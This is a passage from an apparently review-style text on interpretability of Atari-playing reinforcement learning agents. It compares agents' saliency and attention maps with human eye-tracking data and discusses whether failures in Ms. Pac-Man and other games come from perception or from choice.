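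Relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps before the agent got stuck, and it nearly vanished after the ball was lost. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the agent had too little experience of screens with almost no bricks left. It had learned to press fire early in the game but didn't do so on an unfamiliar screen.

In Video Pinball, their agent never used the flippers, the bats that keep the ball in play, and the flippers were dark on its relevance maps. It steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid a penalty. It first sent the ball through one scoring switch four times, which earned an extra ball. Meanwhile, its maps highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. The maps then stopped highlighting the icons, and the agent moved the ball to a second switch, where it could keep scoring indefinitely.

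Here the agent's moves support the reading of the map, since an agent that never presses the flipper button doesn't need the flippers' positions. Watching the agent play would also have revealed the nudging, but the shift from the icons to the second switch would have been harder to notice without a map.

### Two balls in Pong

To find out what makes an agent attend to one object over another, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong that look nearly the same but reward different things.

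| Version | White ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 if it gets past the opponent, −1 if the agent misses it | None |
| Distractor | Same as baseline | Bounces off both paddles and earns nothing |
| Dual | Same as baseline | Passes through the opponent; +1 if the agent hits it, −1 if the agent misses it |

They trained 50 A2C agents on each version. Agents in the distractor version attended mostly to the white ball, and agents in the dual version attended more to the yellow one. This makes sense because every hit on the yellow ball earns a point immediately, while a hit on the white ball scores only if the opponent then misses. The profiles from these two versions were almost completely separate, with an $R$ of 0.97.

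In all three versions, attention moved during training first to the score displays, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with a rise in the score. Because the agent can only influence the game through its own paddle, attention to that paddle is a more useful sign of progress than attention to the balls.

The researchers then forced agents to choose between the balls. In each of 100 trials, both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment but too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Across 20 agents from each version, agents more often hit the ball that got more of their attention. Agents from the distractor version still sometimes went for the yellow ball, which kept some of their attention although it had never earned them anything.

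Beylier and colleagues see this as misplaced attention, but the agents may have had trouble telling the balls apart. The agents receive the picture in greyscale, where the white ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow ball about 226 (calculated with the standard conversion). In the distractor version, the balls also bounce in the same way. The clearest difference is that the opponent's paddle always follows the white ball, so an agent might have to track both balls to work out which one matters.

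This also weakens one of the study's controls. When the researchers trained new agents with the two colours swapped, the preferences stayed the same. That rules out a preference for the slightly brighter ball, but the swap hardly changed the agents' input.

A further experiment separated the effects of an object's size and speed. When the ball was twice as large, its share of attention was much higher even before training, so part of the difference comes from the measurement. When the ball was faster but looked the same, the agent's own paddle gained attention during training and eventually received more than the opponent's. A faster ball leaves less room for error in positioning the paddle, so this shift probably reflects a real change in how the agent plays. Each setting had only three agents.

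### Buttons that stay in one place

The same method works for inputs other than pictures. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated human arm using vision and proprioception (the sense of where the joints are and how they are moving). In one task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour shown on a display. The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision. Since the buttons never moved, an agent could look at the display and then repeat a memorised movement.

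New agents trained with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). A repeat with gradient maps found a difference in the same direction but wasn't conclusive. The agents with moving buttons also played far worse, averaging −4.5 points against 76.4, so the comparison is between skilled agents and agents that had barely learned the task. The result still suggests how an agent can come to depend on a fixed layout, like the Space Invaders agents that failed when the shields moved by three pixels.

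### The missing maze in Ms. Pac-Man

Researchers must choose which objects to count, and the choice affects the two main games very differently. For Space Invaders, Beylier and colleagues list the cannon, shields, shots, aliens and score, which cover nearly everything a player needs. For Ms. Pac-Man, they list Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts, the fruit, the remaining lives and the score, but leave out the walls, pellets and power pills, which are most of what a player uses to decide where to go.

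The profile leaves out attention to anything not on the list, which can hide large changes. Suppose 20% of the relevance in a frame falls on the ghosts, 30% on the other listed objects and 50% on the rest of the screen. The ghosts' share of the profile is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Later in training, the agent attends more to the pellets, which are not on the list, and the split becomes 10% on the ghosts, 15% on the other listed objects and 75% on the rest of the screen. The ghosts' share of the profile is now 10 out of 25, which is still 40%, although their share of the total relevance has halved.

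The length of the list also affects which labelling mistakes matter most. Beylier and colleagues tested this in a simulated driving task by introducing errors into some labels. Removing an object's label had a larger effect on profiles with a few broad categories, while swapping one label for another had a larger effect on the profile with the smallest categories.

Putting all four ghosts in one category also means that an agent that attends only to the most distant ghost could have the same profile as one that attends only to the nearest. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that a list of objects can obscure relations such as distance and speed. A researcher could label each ghost and corridor separately, but would have to update the labels as the ghosts move.

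Averaging over frames can also hide the moments that matter most. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their trained Breakout agent's Q-values were nearly equal for all moves most of the time, and differed clearly only when a falling ball was low enough that the agent had to act. An average over 50 frames mixes these moments with many in which the choice of move hardly matters.

The published formula gives more weight to frames with larger outputs, since LRP divides up the whole output. For a DQN agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, a frame with an output of 2 would count a fifth as much as one with an output of 10. The Q-values should be low when the ghosts have Ms. Pac-Man cornered, so those frames would contribute least to the profile. The rule against overlapping objects also excludes the frames in which a ghost catches her.

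## Comparing an agent's attention with human gaze

If an agent puts 30% of its attention on the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, its attention profile alone doesn't show whether that is too little, because a researcher can only compare it with other agents' profiles. Another standard is where skilled human players look, which an eye tracker can record.

### Four players and an eye tracker

Most of these comparisons use recordings released with *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). Four amateurs played 20 games they knew, including Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, for a total of 117 hours. The eye tracker took 1,000 readings a second, with an average error of less than 1% of the screen's width.

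The game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held a key down, it ran at 20 frames a second, a third of the normal speed. People need 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed they respond to a picture from at least 15 frames earlier. Stopping the game pairs each move with the picture that prompted it and gives the player time to look around. In Frostbite, a player looked once at one simple frame and spent 217 milliseconds on it, but looked several times at a complicated frame and spent 1,158 milliseconds.

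In 15-minute sessions, the players averaged 28,031 points at Ms. Pac-Man and 3,527 at Space Invaders, far more than the 15,693 and 1,652 scored by the professional tester in Mnih and colleagues' comparison. Both had 18,000 frames in which to score, the players over 15 minutes at 20 frames a second and the tester over five minutes at 60. Measured against these players, DQN's 2015 scores come to about 7% at Ms. Pac-Man and 54% at Space Invaders. The players and the tester were different people, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. But DQN had no time pressure, which may partly explain why it beat the tester at Space Invaders.

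In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) doubt the quality of the recordings because agents they trained to copy the recorded moves played badly. They made their own recordings of 15 games, and suggest that the original players may have made poor choices. The high scores are evidence against that explanation, at least for Ms. Pac-Man.

Agents make mistakes that good players don't, so they often reach screens that appear nowhere in the recordings. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network for each of six games to predict where a person would look. Each network takes four successive greyscale frames, shrinks them through three convolutional layers, and enlarges the result through three more layers. The output gives each pixel's probability of attracting the player's gaze. On recordings kept out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real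 gaze.

The accuracy of gaze prediction for Ms. Pac-Man is uncertain. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.666 for Ms. Pac-Man and 0.447 for Montezuma's Revenge, while Zhang and colleagues, using a very similar network and the same recordings, report 0.453 and 0.683. One of the tables has probably swapped the two games. Gaze in Ms. Pac-Man is either the easiest or the hardest to predict among Guo and colleagues' six games, depending on which table is wrong.

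### Two measures of similarity

To compare two maps, Guo and colleagues first rescale each one so that its values add up to 1. They then compute two numbers. With $Q$ as the human map and $P$ as the agent's, Pearson's correlation coefficient (CC) is

$$CC = \frac{\sigma(P,Q)}{\sigma_P \, \sigma_Q}$$

where $\sigma(P,Q)$ is the covariance of the two maps and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which SARFA also uses, is

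$$KL = \sum_i Q_i \ln \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is 0 for identical maps and grows as they move apart.

The table compares two made-up agents with a person on a screen of four cells.

| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | CC with the human | KL from the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Agent A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
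| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.58 | 1.08 |

The average cell in every map is 0.25. For the correlation, subtract this from each cell, multiply the human's differences by the agent's, and add up the products. For agent A the sum is 0.09. The squared differences add up to 0.27 for the human and 0.09 for the agent, so

$$CC = \frac{0.09}{\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.09}} \approx 0.58.$$

Agent B's sum is −0.09, which reverses the sign. The divergences are

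$$KL_A = 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.39 - 0.14 = 0.25$$

$$KL_B = 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.1} + 2 \times 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 1.36 - 0.28 = 1.08$$

The remaining cells add nothing, because the human and the agent give them the same value. Agent B does badly mainly because it gives almost no attention to the cell that the human looks at most.

Guo and colleagues use KL as well as CC because players can attend to things without looking at them, which is called covert attention. An agent that attends to a second ghost shouldn't be penalized if the player was following that ghost without looking at it. KL is meant to penalize only what the agent misses. If the human and agent A swap maps, so that the agent now neglects one of two cells that the person looks at, CC stays at 0.58 but KL rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

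Extra attention still affects KL, because each map has to add up to 1 and whatever agent A puts on the second cell leaves less for the first. KL is also very sensitive to zeros in the agent's map. With Guo and colleagues' constant, a cell that gets a tenth of the human's gaze and none of the agent's attention adds about 3.4 to the total. A blur map can be at or near zero over plain background, so a person's glance down an empty corridor could make an agent look much less human-like than it is.

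### Similarity rises with training

Guo and colleagues trained 540 PPO agents, varying only the game, the random seed and the discount factor. The six games were Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, so the results don't cover Space Invaders. For each game, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play and made blur maps for the agents at different stages of training.

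Training raised the average correlation between the agents' attention and predicted human gaze from 0.170 to 0.320, so more than half of the final similarity was present before the agents had learned anything. In Ms. Pac-Man, similarity fell at first and then rose. In Guo and colleagues' example, the fully trained agents attended to Ms. Pac-Man and a ghost, as a person would.

The agents' scores rose along with the similarity between their attention and human gaze. To check whether this was specific to human gaze, Guo and colleagues also compared the agents' maps with two simpler ones, one showing how fast each part of the picture moves and the other marking whatever stands out by colour, brightness or edge direction. The table gives the correlation, over the course of training, between an agent's score and the similarity (CC) of its attention map to each kind of map. It omits Montezuma's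 Revenge because the agents never scored in that game.

| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Conspicuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 | −0.661 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 | −0.078 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 | 0.688 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 | −0.586 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 | −0.653 |
| Mean | 0.813 | 0.404 | −0.258 |

On average, similarity to human gaze followed the score much more closely than similarity to the motion map did, but most of that difference comes from Frostbite and Seaquest. In Ms. Pac-Man, motion followed the score almost as closely as gaze (0.819 against 0.910), and each figure rests on only ten points in training, too few to separate the two. The ghosts and Ms. Pac-Man are what moves in that game, so the agents may simply have become more sensitive to moving objects.

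Guo and colleagues had only predicted gaze for these frames, so they repeated the analysis on frames from the human recordings, using the players' actual gaze. Similarity again rose with the score in most games, including Ms. Pac-Man. In Frostbite the relation was weak by one measure and slightly negative by another, and neither result was significant.

They also looked at ready-made agents trained with other algorithms, including DQN, Rainbow, A2C and two evolutionary methods, which change networks at random and keep the best. Agents with higher scores tended to have more human-like attention maps, with an average correlation of 0.631 over five games. The correlation was highest in Ms. Pac-Man (0.927) and lowest in Frostbite (0.298), where it could be due to chance. Each game's correlation is based on 24 agents, but several share an algorithm. Beylier and colleagues found that agents trained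 with the same algorithm have similar attention profiles, so these 24 agents provide less evidence than 24 unrelated ones would.

### Looking less far ahead

Guo and colleagues also tried seven discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999. At DQN's pace of play, a reward counts half as much as an immediate one when it is about half a second away with a factor of 0.9, five seconds away with the usual 0.99, and eight minutes away with 0.9999.

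Averaged over the games, the agents' attention was most similar to human gaze when they were trained with a discount factor of 0.9. Agents trained with higher values also attended to things that matter only later, such as the number of lives left in Breakout or the oxygen gauge in Seaquest. People seldom look at these, perhaps because they remember them and check only occasionally.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 had the most human-like attention and scored 18% more than the agent with 0.99. Its attention stayed mostly on Ms. Pac-Man, where people also look, while agents with higher discount factors spread their attention to other objects. The higher score is surprising because a lower discount factor gives less weight to future rewards, and the game seems to reward planning. Guo and colleagues suggest that giving slightly less weight to later rewards helps an agent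 deal with the most urgent threats.

The agent whose attention was most like human gaze didn't always score highest. In Seaquest, attention was closest to human gaze at 0.5, but Guo and colleagues report that the agent at 0.9 scored 15% higher than the default.

### Whether human-like attention causes high scores

These correlations can't establish that agents play better *because* they attend to what people look at. Training raises the score and also changes the maps, and any two quantities that climb steadily together will be strongly correlated. In Guo and colleagues' averages, similarity to human gaze rose almost exactly in step with training ($r$ = 0.992), so it would have correlated just as strongly with anything else that improved steadily.

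The other comparisons have the same problem. A better algorithm could raise the score and separately make attention more human-like. Changing the discount factor changes what the agent is trained to predict, which affects both its moves and its attention map.

Nikulin and colleagues got results that go against the pattern. They compared the gaze recordings with the built-in attention maps of five designs, including DAQN and RS-PPO, which they adapted from other researchers' earlier work. They rescaled each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged its values at the points where people looked. A result of 1 means that those points were, on average, one standard deviation brighter than the map as a whole.

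| Design | Ms. Pac-Man score | Ms. Pac-Man gaze match | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders gaze match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQN | 3,111 | 0.88 | 2,096 | 1.90 |
| RS-PPO | 3,943 | 0.94 | 2,562 | 1.78 |
| Sparse | 5,421 | 0.63 | 9,359 | 1.66 |
| Sparse, features added up | 4,317 | 0.62 | 1,847 | 1.57 |
| Dense, features added up | 4,977 | −0.14 | 1,549 | −0.23 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the two designs with the most human-like attention maps had the two lowest scores. Five designs are too few to show that human-like attention lowers scores, but an agent evidently doesn't need it to outscore other agents.

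Every design except Dense matched human gaze better in Space Invaders than in Ms. Pac-Man. Some of this could be because people look at the same few places for most of a game. Nikulin and colleagues therefore also used a measure on which favouring those places does not raise the score, and 0.5 is chance. Sparse scored 0.656 in Space Invaders but only 0.520 in Ms. Pac-Man, so its map there was almost no help in predicting where a person would look at a given moment.

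A direct test is to push an agent's attention toward human gaze and check whether it plays better. Researchers have mostly done this with imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human moves instead of seeking reward. When Zhang and colleagues added predicted gaze to such a network's input, scores rose in 19 of 20 games, by an average of 115%. About half of that average comes from Breakout, where the score rose by 1,138%. In Space Invaders, gaze made the network 9% more accurate at predicting the player's moves but raised its score by only 0.45%.

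Banayeeanzade and colleagues used gaze only during training. They penalised the network when activity in its last convolutional layer didn't match where the player was looking. Scores rose in 12 of 15 games, by 13% on average, but by only 2% in Ms. Pac-Man. They then displayed the player's previous move on the training pictures, a misleading cue because a network can learn to repeat that move instead of responding to the game. Training with gaze then helped more, raising scores by 27% on average and by 14% in Ms. Pac-Man.

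These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, and they show that gaze can keep a network from relying on the wrong cue. But a person's gaze is especially useful to a network that copies that person, because it helps show which of several ghosts or pellets the person was responding to. An agent that learns from reward does not copy anyone, so it may benefit less from gaze.

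### Maps learned from the moves themselves

Researchers can also try to infer what people attend to from their moves, without an eye tracker. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Henrik Krauss and Takehisa Yairi trained two networks together. The first divides the screen into 21 × 21 cells and selects which to keep, and the second predicts the player's move from what is left. During training, they filled the rejected cells with content from another, randomly chosen frame, so the first network had to keep the cells needed for the second's prediction. A setting limits how much of the screen the first network can keep.

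They did this for the human players in the Atari-HEAD recordings and for agents trained with M-DQN, a variant of DQN. The table shows the share of the screen needed to reach 97% of the best accuracy. They didn't test shares below 0.020, so the human figures for Freeway and Seaquest could be lower.

| Game | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Space Invaders | 0.059 | 0.033 |
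| Enduro | 0.065 | 0.078 |
| Freeway | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Riverraid | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| Seaquest | 0.054 | 0.020 |

In every game except Enduro, the agents' moves depended on more of the screen than the humans' moves did. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that people attend to fewer regions than agents do. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's map covered distant ghosts and small items, while the human map covered the area close to where people look, including nearby objects that mattered.

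The agent's attention and the humans' gaze both covered about twice as much of the screen in Ms. Pac-Man as in Space Invaders, which supports the idea that a player has more to keep track of in the maze. But the agent's attention covered about 1.7 times as much of the screen as the humans' gaze in Ms. Pac-Man and 1.8 times as much in Space Invaders. Because these ratios are so similar, the agent's wider attention can't by itself explain why agents had trouble with only one of these games.

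The cells that the first network selects may not be the ones a player used to decide. Players often hold a key down for a while, and the input is a stack of four frames, so a network could detect which way Ms. Pac-Man is moving and predict that she will continue. The cells showing her would then be enough for the prediction, even if the player chose the route because of something elsewhere on the screen. The first network also processes the whole screen before it selects any cells, so its selection can carry information about the cells it rejects.

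Krauss and Yairi compared these maps with a prediction of where people had looked over the past three seconds. Their score divides the share of predicted gaze that falls in the chosen cells by the share of the screen those cells cover. A map covering 5% of the screen and 20% of the predicted gaze scores 4, while a random map scores 1 on average. The human maps averaged 3.75 and the agents' maps 3.25, a difference that could be chance ($p$ = 0.065). The human maps had their largest lead in Ms. Pac-Man, but in Space Invaders the agent's map was closer to human gaze, at 3.98 against 3.34 for the human map.

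People tend to look near the middle of a screen, so a map that always marked the middle would overlap with their gaze. Krauss and Yairi tested such a map, with as many cells as the human one, and it averaged 2.92. The human maps scored higher in five of the six games, including Ms. Pac-Man (3.21 against 2.21). In Enduro, where the road runs up the middle, the central map scored higher, with 5.05 against 3.36. The difference over all six games wasn't significant ($p$ = 0.159). Krauss and Yairi didn't test a map centred on the player's character, which might have been harder to beat.

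They also trained agents that saw only what the human maps let through, but these did not score significantly higher than ordinary agents.

### What an eye tracker misses

In the 19th century, Hermann von Helmholtz kept his eyes on a point of light in a dark room and found that he could attend to a region away from it, as *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* recounts. Eye trackers can measure this covert attention only indirectly, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*.

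This is a particular problem in Ms. Pac-Man, which has four ghosts. *Eye fixation during multiple object attention is based on a representation of discrete spatial foci* reports that people who had to follow several targets at once fixed their eyes on a point between them that never coincided with any target. A player who does this could be watching two ghosts while the eye tracker records a look at a wall. An agent whose attention map highlights both ghosts would then get a low similarity score, even though it attends to the same things as the player.

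Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, tried to measure how much people rely on what they aren't looking at. They trained networks to predict players' moves in the Atari-HEAD recordings, with and without different kinds of information. In some versions, they blanked out everything more than six degrees from the player's gaze, leaving a circle that covers about 9% of the screen (calculated from the screen's size).

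| Information removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything outside the circle | 35–44% |
| The gaze positions | 2–3% |
| Earlier frames, from the past two seconds or so | 2–16% |

The losses are medians over 20 games, relative to a network's improvement over always guessing the most common move. In one Space Invaders example, the player looks at the aliens while the cannon is under a shield, then moves right to get a clear shot. The networks that saw the whole screen predicted this move, while those that saw only the circle predicted that the player would fire at once.

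The result is good evidence that gaze leaves out much of what a player's decisions depend on. But the 35–44% doesn't measure covert attention, because the player may have remembered where the cannon was, and a network can use clues the player never noticed. The comparison is also lopsided, because the networks lost about nine-tenths of the picture. Krauss and Yairi did not run the opposite test of hiding the circle and keeping the rest.

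When an agent's attention map is dark where people look, the agent may not be missing anything. People may look at a ghost only to confirm that it is harmless, in which case looking doesn't change their next move.

### An agent that has to move its eyes

Ordinary agents receive the whole screen at once, so they have no gaze to compare with a person's. Lorenz and colleagues built CR-Eyes to be more like a human player. It sees one patch of the screen at a time, which leaves a record of where it looked. Like the people in the recorded human games, it could pause the game, though pausing slightly reduced its reward. Its games took a different course from the recorded ones, so the researchers couldn't directly compare where the agent and the people looked. Instead, they trained a network on the recordings to predict where people would have looked in the agent's games.

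Over a whole game of Seaquest, people looked mostly at the centre of the screen and the agent mostly at the upper left, but the agent's games were much shorter. When Lorenz and colleagues cut the human recording to the same length, the human and agent attention maps were much more alike, though the order of the looks still differed. The agent often failed to look at its own character and missed approaching enemies that people noticed.

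A map averaged over a whole game can't show whether a player and an agent look at the same things at the same time. Suppose each spends half the game looking at a ghost on the left and half looking at a ghost on the right. Their average maps are identical, even if the player always looks at the closer ghost and the agent always looks at the other one. Guo and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing maps frame by frame before averaging the results.

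People mainly paused the game in complicated situations, while the agent mostly paused it shortly before it lost. Lorenz and colleagues think the agent may have failed to combine its separate looks into an understanding of how the game works. They also point out that it had no peripheral vision, so unlike a person, it couldn't detect an enemy at the edge of its view and then look directly at it.

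## Telling whether a failure lies in seeing or in choosing

An agent can run into a ghost because it ignores the ghost, or because it takes the ghost into account and still moves the wrong way. Greydanus et al. and Guo et al. both used blur maps to investigate which happens in Ms. Pac-Man, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Weak agents that watched the wrong things

Greydanus and colleagues' A3C agents never surpassed human players at Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite or Enduro, so the researchers used policy maps to look for the reason.

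The corridors behind Ms. Pac-Man change appearance as she eats pellets, and several partly trained agents seemed to track these corridors to work out where she was. The maps were dark on Ms. Pac-Man herself and on the ghosts, including a red ghost in the published example.

In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating ice platforms to build an igloo. The agent's map was bright on the goal at the top of the screen and dark on the platform it had to land on next. In Enduro, the map was bright on the distant mountains and dark on a car the agent needed to avoid. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the agent used the mountains to steer.

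All three maps suggest a failure of seeing, but the evidence is weak because the paper shows one frame from each game and doesn't report how often the pattern occurred. Changing the game could test the claim about corridors. If an agent locates Ms. Pac-Man by the missing pellets, putting pellets back behind her should confuse it, while hiding her icon should make little difference.

### What a lost life costs

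Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the agents ignored the ghosts because of how the game awards points. An agent gets zero reward when a ghost catches Ms. Pac-Man. People know that getting caught is bad, but the researchers think the rewards were too sparse for the agents to learn this.

A capture still reduces the agent's future reward, because the agent can't eat pellets while the game restarts or after it ends. Guo and colleagues describe losing a life as a large penalty, although the game doesn't deduct any points.

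The expected reward an agent loses when it is captured depends on when a training episode ends. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.2 points per decision, after clipping. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected future reward is 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. If the episode ends when the agent loses a life, a capture reduces this to zero.

The agent loses much less when it is caught if the episode continues until the game is over. If the restart takes three seconds, or 45 decisions at DQN's pace, the expected reward at the moment of capture is 20 × 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 12.7, a loss of about 7.3. Losing a life also brings the end of the game closer, but if that is still a minute away, the discount factor reduces a loss of 20 points to about 0.002. The agent therefore has some reason to avoid the ghosts, but almost none to save lives for later.

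Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, say that agents often have trouble learning the significance of a lost life when episodes end only with the game. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) says that ending the episode at each lost life makes an agent more averse to risk. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) says that this rule signals that losing a life should be avoided at all costs. That is too strong, because the agent would still accept losing a life if it earned a large enough reward first.

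Treating every lost life as the end of the game doesn't always help. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) found that it improved scores in some simpler games, but cites earlier work in which it hurt performance in others. An agent trained this way can't learn that the game continues until it loses its last life.

Greydanus and colleagues don't say whether their training episodes ended when the agent lost a life. If the episodes continued after a capture, their explanation is more plausible, but it still can't account for the difference between the two main games, because Space Invaders doesn't deduct points for a lost life either, and their agent played it well. Machado and colleagues note that DQN's training episodes ended at each lost life, yet DQN did badly at Ms. Pac-Man. Training the same A3C agent under both rules would show whether the ghosts become brighter on its maps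 and whether it gets caught less often.

### Sorting failures by human gaze

To classify mistakes without interpreting each map by eye, Guo and colleagues saved 100 failure states from each game, which are frames recorded just before an agent loses a life. They again used CC and KL to measure how closely the agents' attention matched predicted human gaze, both in these frames and in 100 ordinary ones.

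If the match is worse in failure states, they infer that the agents tend to miss things that matter. If it is better, they infer that the agents attend to the right things but choose badly. They left out Freeway because their agents played it almost perfectly.

Both kinds of mistake occurred in Breakout. In one frame, the agent's map was dark on the ball, where a person would look. In another, the agent's map and the human map were both bright on the ball, and the agent could still have reached it but missed.

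Guo and colleagues also tested the agents on late-game screens they had never reached. They used 100 frames per game from the human recordings, all with scores higher than the agents' best. The cut-off was 3,000 points for Ms. Pac-Man and only 320 for Frostbite. The table shows how the agents' match with human attention differed between these frames and ordinary ones.

| Game | Just before losing a life | Late-game screens |
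|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Worse | Worse |
| Frostbite | Worse | Worse |
| Breakout | Examples of both kinds of mistake | Worse by CC, about the same by KL |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Better | Better |
| Seaquest | Better | Better |

In one failure state from Montezuma's Revenge, the agents attended to the bottom of a ladder instead of their character and a nearby enemy. In Frostbite, they attended to the igloo's entrance while an enemy approached the character from the left. Greydanus and colleagues had also found their Frostbite agent attending to the goal instead of its next step. The two studies used different training algorithms, so their agreement makes it more credible that the failure in Frostbite lies in seeing.

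In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the agents attended to Ms. Pac-Man and to the ghost about to catch her, as a person would, but failed to escape. In Seaquest, both the agents and the human model attended to the empty oxygen gauge, but the agent hadn't gone up for air.

The late-game screens from Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge contained new objects, such as a polar bear, which people attended to and the agents largely didn't. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the objects were familiar but faster and more numerous. Their familiarity explains why the match between the agents' attention and people's didn't get worse in these two games, but not why it improved. Guo and colleagues suspect the late-game screens in these two games were also more dangerous, but say they would need more controlled experiments to be sure.

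In Breakout, the agents still attended to the ball and paddle, but they had never encountered the brick arrangements. Guo and colleagues think this may be why only one of the two measures fell.

### Information the network has and information it uses

Guo and colleagues conclude that Montezuma's Revenge is harder for agents to perceive than Ms. Pac-Man. But their agents never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, so they had no rewards from which to learn that enemies matter. Such agents could ignore even enemies that are easy to see.

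A linear probe can help show whether an agent failed to detect something or detected it and chose badly. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict facts about the game, such as an enemy's position, from a network's activations. It tests whether the network holds that information. A saliency map instead shows whether part of the screen influences the network's output.

Anand and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, trained probes on PPO agents and on an untrained network with random weights. The table gives the F1 score for each game, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, averaged over many facts about the game. The first column of scores comes from always guessing the most common answer.

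| Game | Most common answer | Untrained network | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Space Invaders | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The probe could read the state of Montezuma's Revenge quite well from an untrained network, better than for almost any of the other 21 games. After the network was trained, the probe did no better than guessing. The game therefore doesn't seem especially hard to see. More likely, the network lost the information because training without any reward did nothing to preserve it.

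In both Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the probe recovered somewhat less information from the trained agent than from the untrained network. These similar results don't suggest that training discarded much more information about Ms. Pac-Man than about Space Invaders.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their averages combine many facts, so an agent could have kept track of the ghosts while losing track of something less important. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

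### Two accounts of Ms. Pac-Man

Greydanus and colleagues' maps suggest that agents overlook the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, while Guo and colleagues' results suggest that agents attend to them and choose badly. Both groups used the same blur method, so the type of map can't explain the disagreement, but the studies differed in many other ways.

| | Greydanus and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
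| Algorithm | A3C | PPO |
| Memory from earlier frames | Yes, in a recurrent layer | None described |
| Training | 40 million frames; agents described as partly trained | 200 million samples mentioned for one group of agents |
| Evidence | Videos of several agents, with one published frame | 100 failure states and 100 ordinary frames |
| Standard for good attention | The researchers' judgement | Predicted human gaze |

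The algorithm alone could make a difference. Beylier and colleagues found clearly distinct attention profiles for different algorithms in Ms. Pac-Man, including PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C.

Memory could make the A3C agents look less attentive than they were, because the blur doesn't alter what an agent remembers from earlier frames. A ghost or Ms. Pac-Man could be dark on the map even though the agent was taking that character into account from memory.

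The A3C agents may also have received worse images. Greydanus and colleagues describe shrinking and cropping each frame, but not DQN's step for removing flicker, so the agents might sometimes have failed to see a ghost because it was missing from their input.

Differences in training length could reconcile the two accounts. In Guo and colleagues' study, attention in Ms. Pac-Man first became less like human gaze and then more like it. A partly trained agent could be in the early phase, attending to corridors. With more training, it might learn to attend to the ghosts before it learned how to escape them. Running the failure test on copies of one agent saved at different points in training would show whether this happens.

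An average over 100 frames is stronger evidence than a single example, but it can hide a mixture of causes. The match with human gaze could rise on average even if the agents overlooked the ghost in 20 of the 100 captures. Guo and colleagues also averaged the maps of five agents trained from different seeds. A ghost could therefore be bright on the combined map because the other four agents attended to it, even if the agent that got caught missed it.

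The predictions of human gaze may also be least reliable in failure states, because the recordings of good players contain relatively few disasters.

### Just before a capture

The better match in Ms. Pac-Man might also come from how close the characters are on the screen. Just before a capture, Ms. Pac-Man and a ghost are almost touching, so an agent that attends to either one will produce a map that is bright near both.

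Suppose a screen is divided into 100 squares. A person splits their gaze equally between Ms. Pac-Man and the nearest ghost, while an agent attends only to Ms. Pac-Man. When she and the ghost are in different squares, the correlation between the person's and the agent's attention maps is about 0.70, and the KL divergence is about 17. When the ghost enters her square, all the attention in both maps is on that square, so the correlation rises to 1 and the KL divergence drops to 0, both of which indicate a perfect match. The agent looks more human-like on both measures, although it has ignored the ghost throughout.

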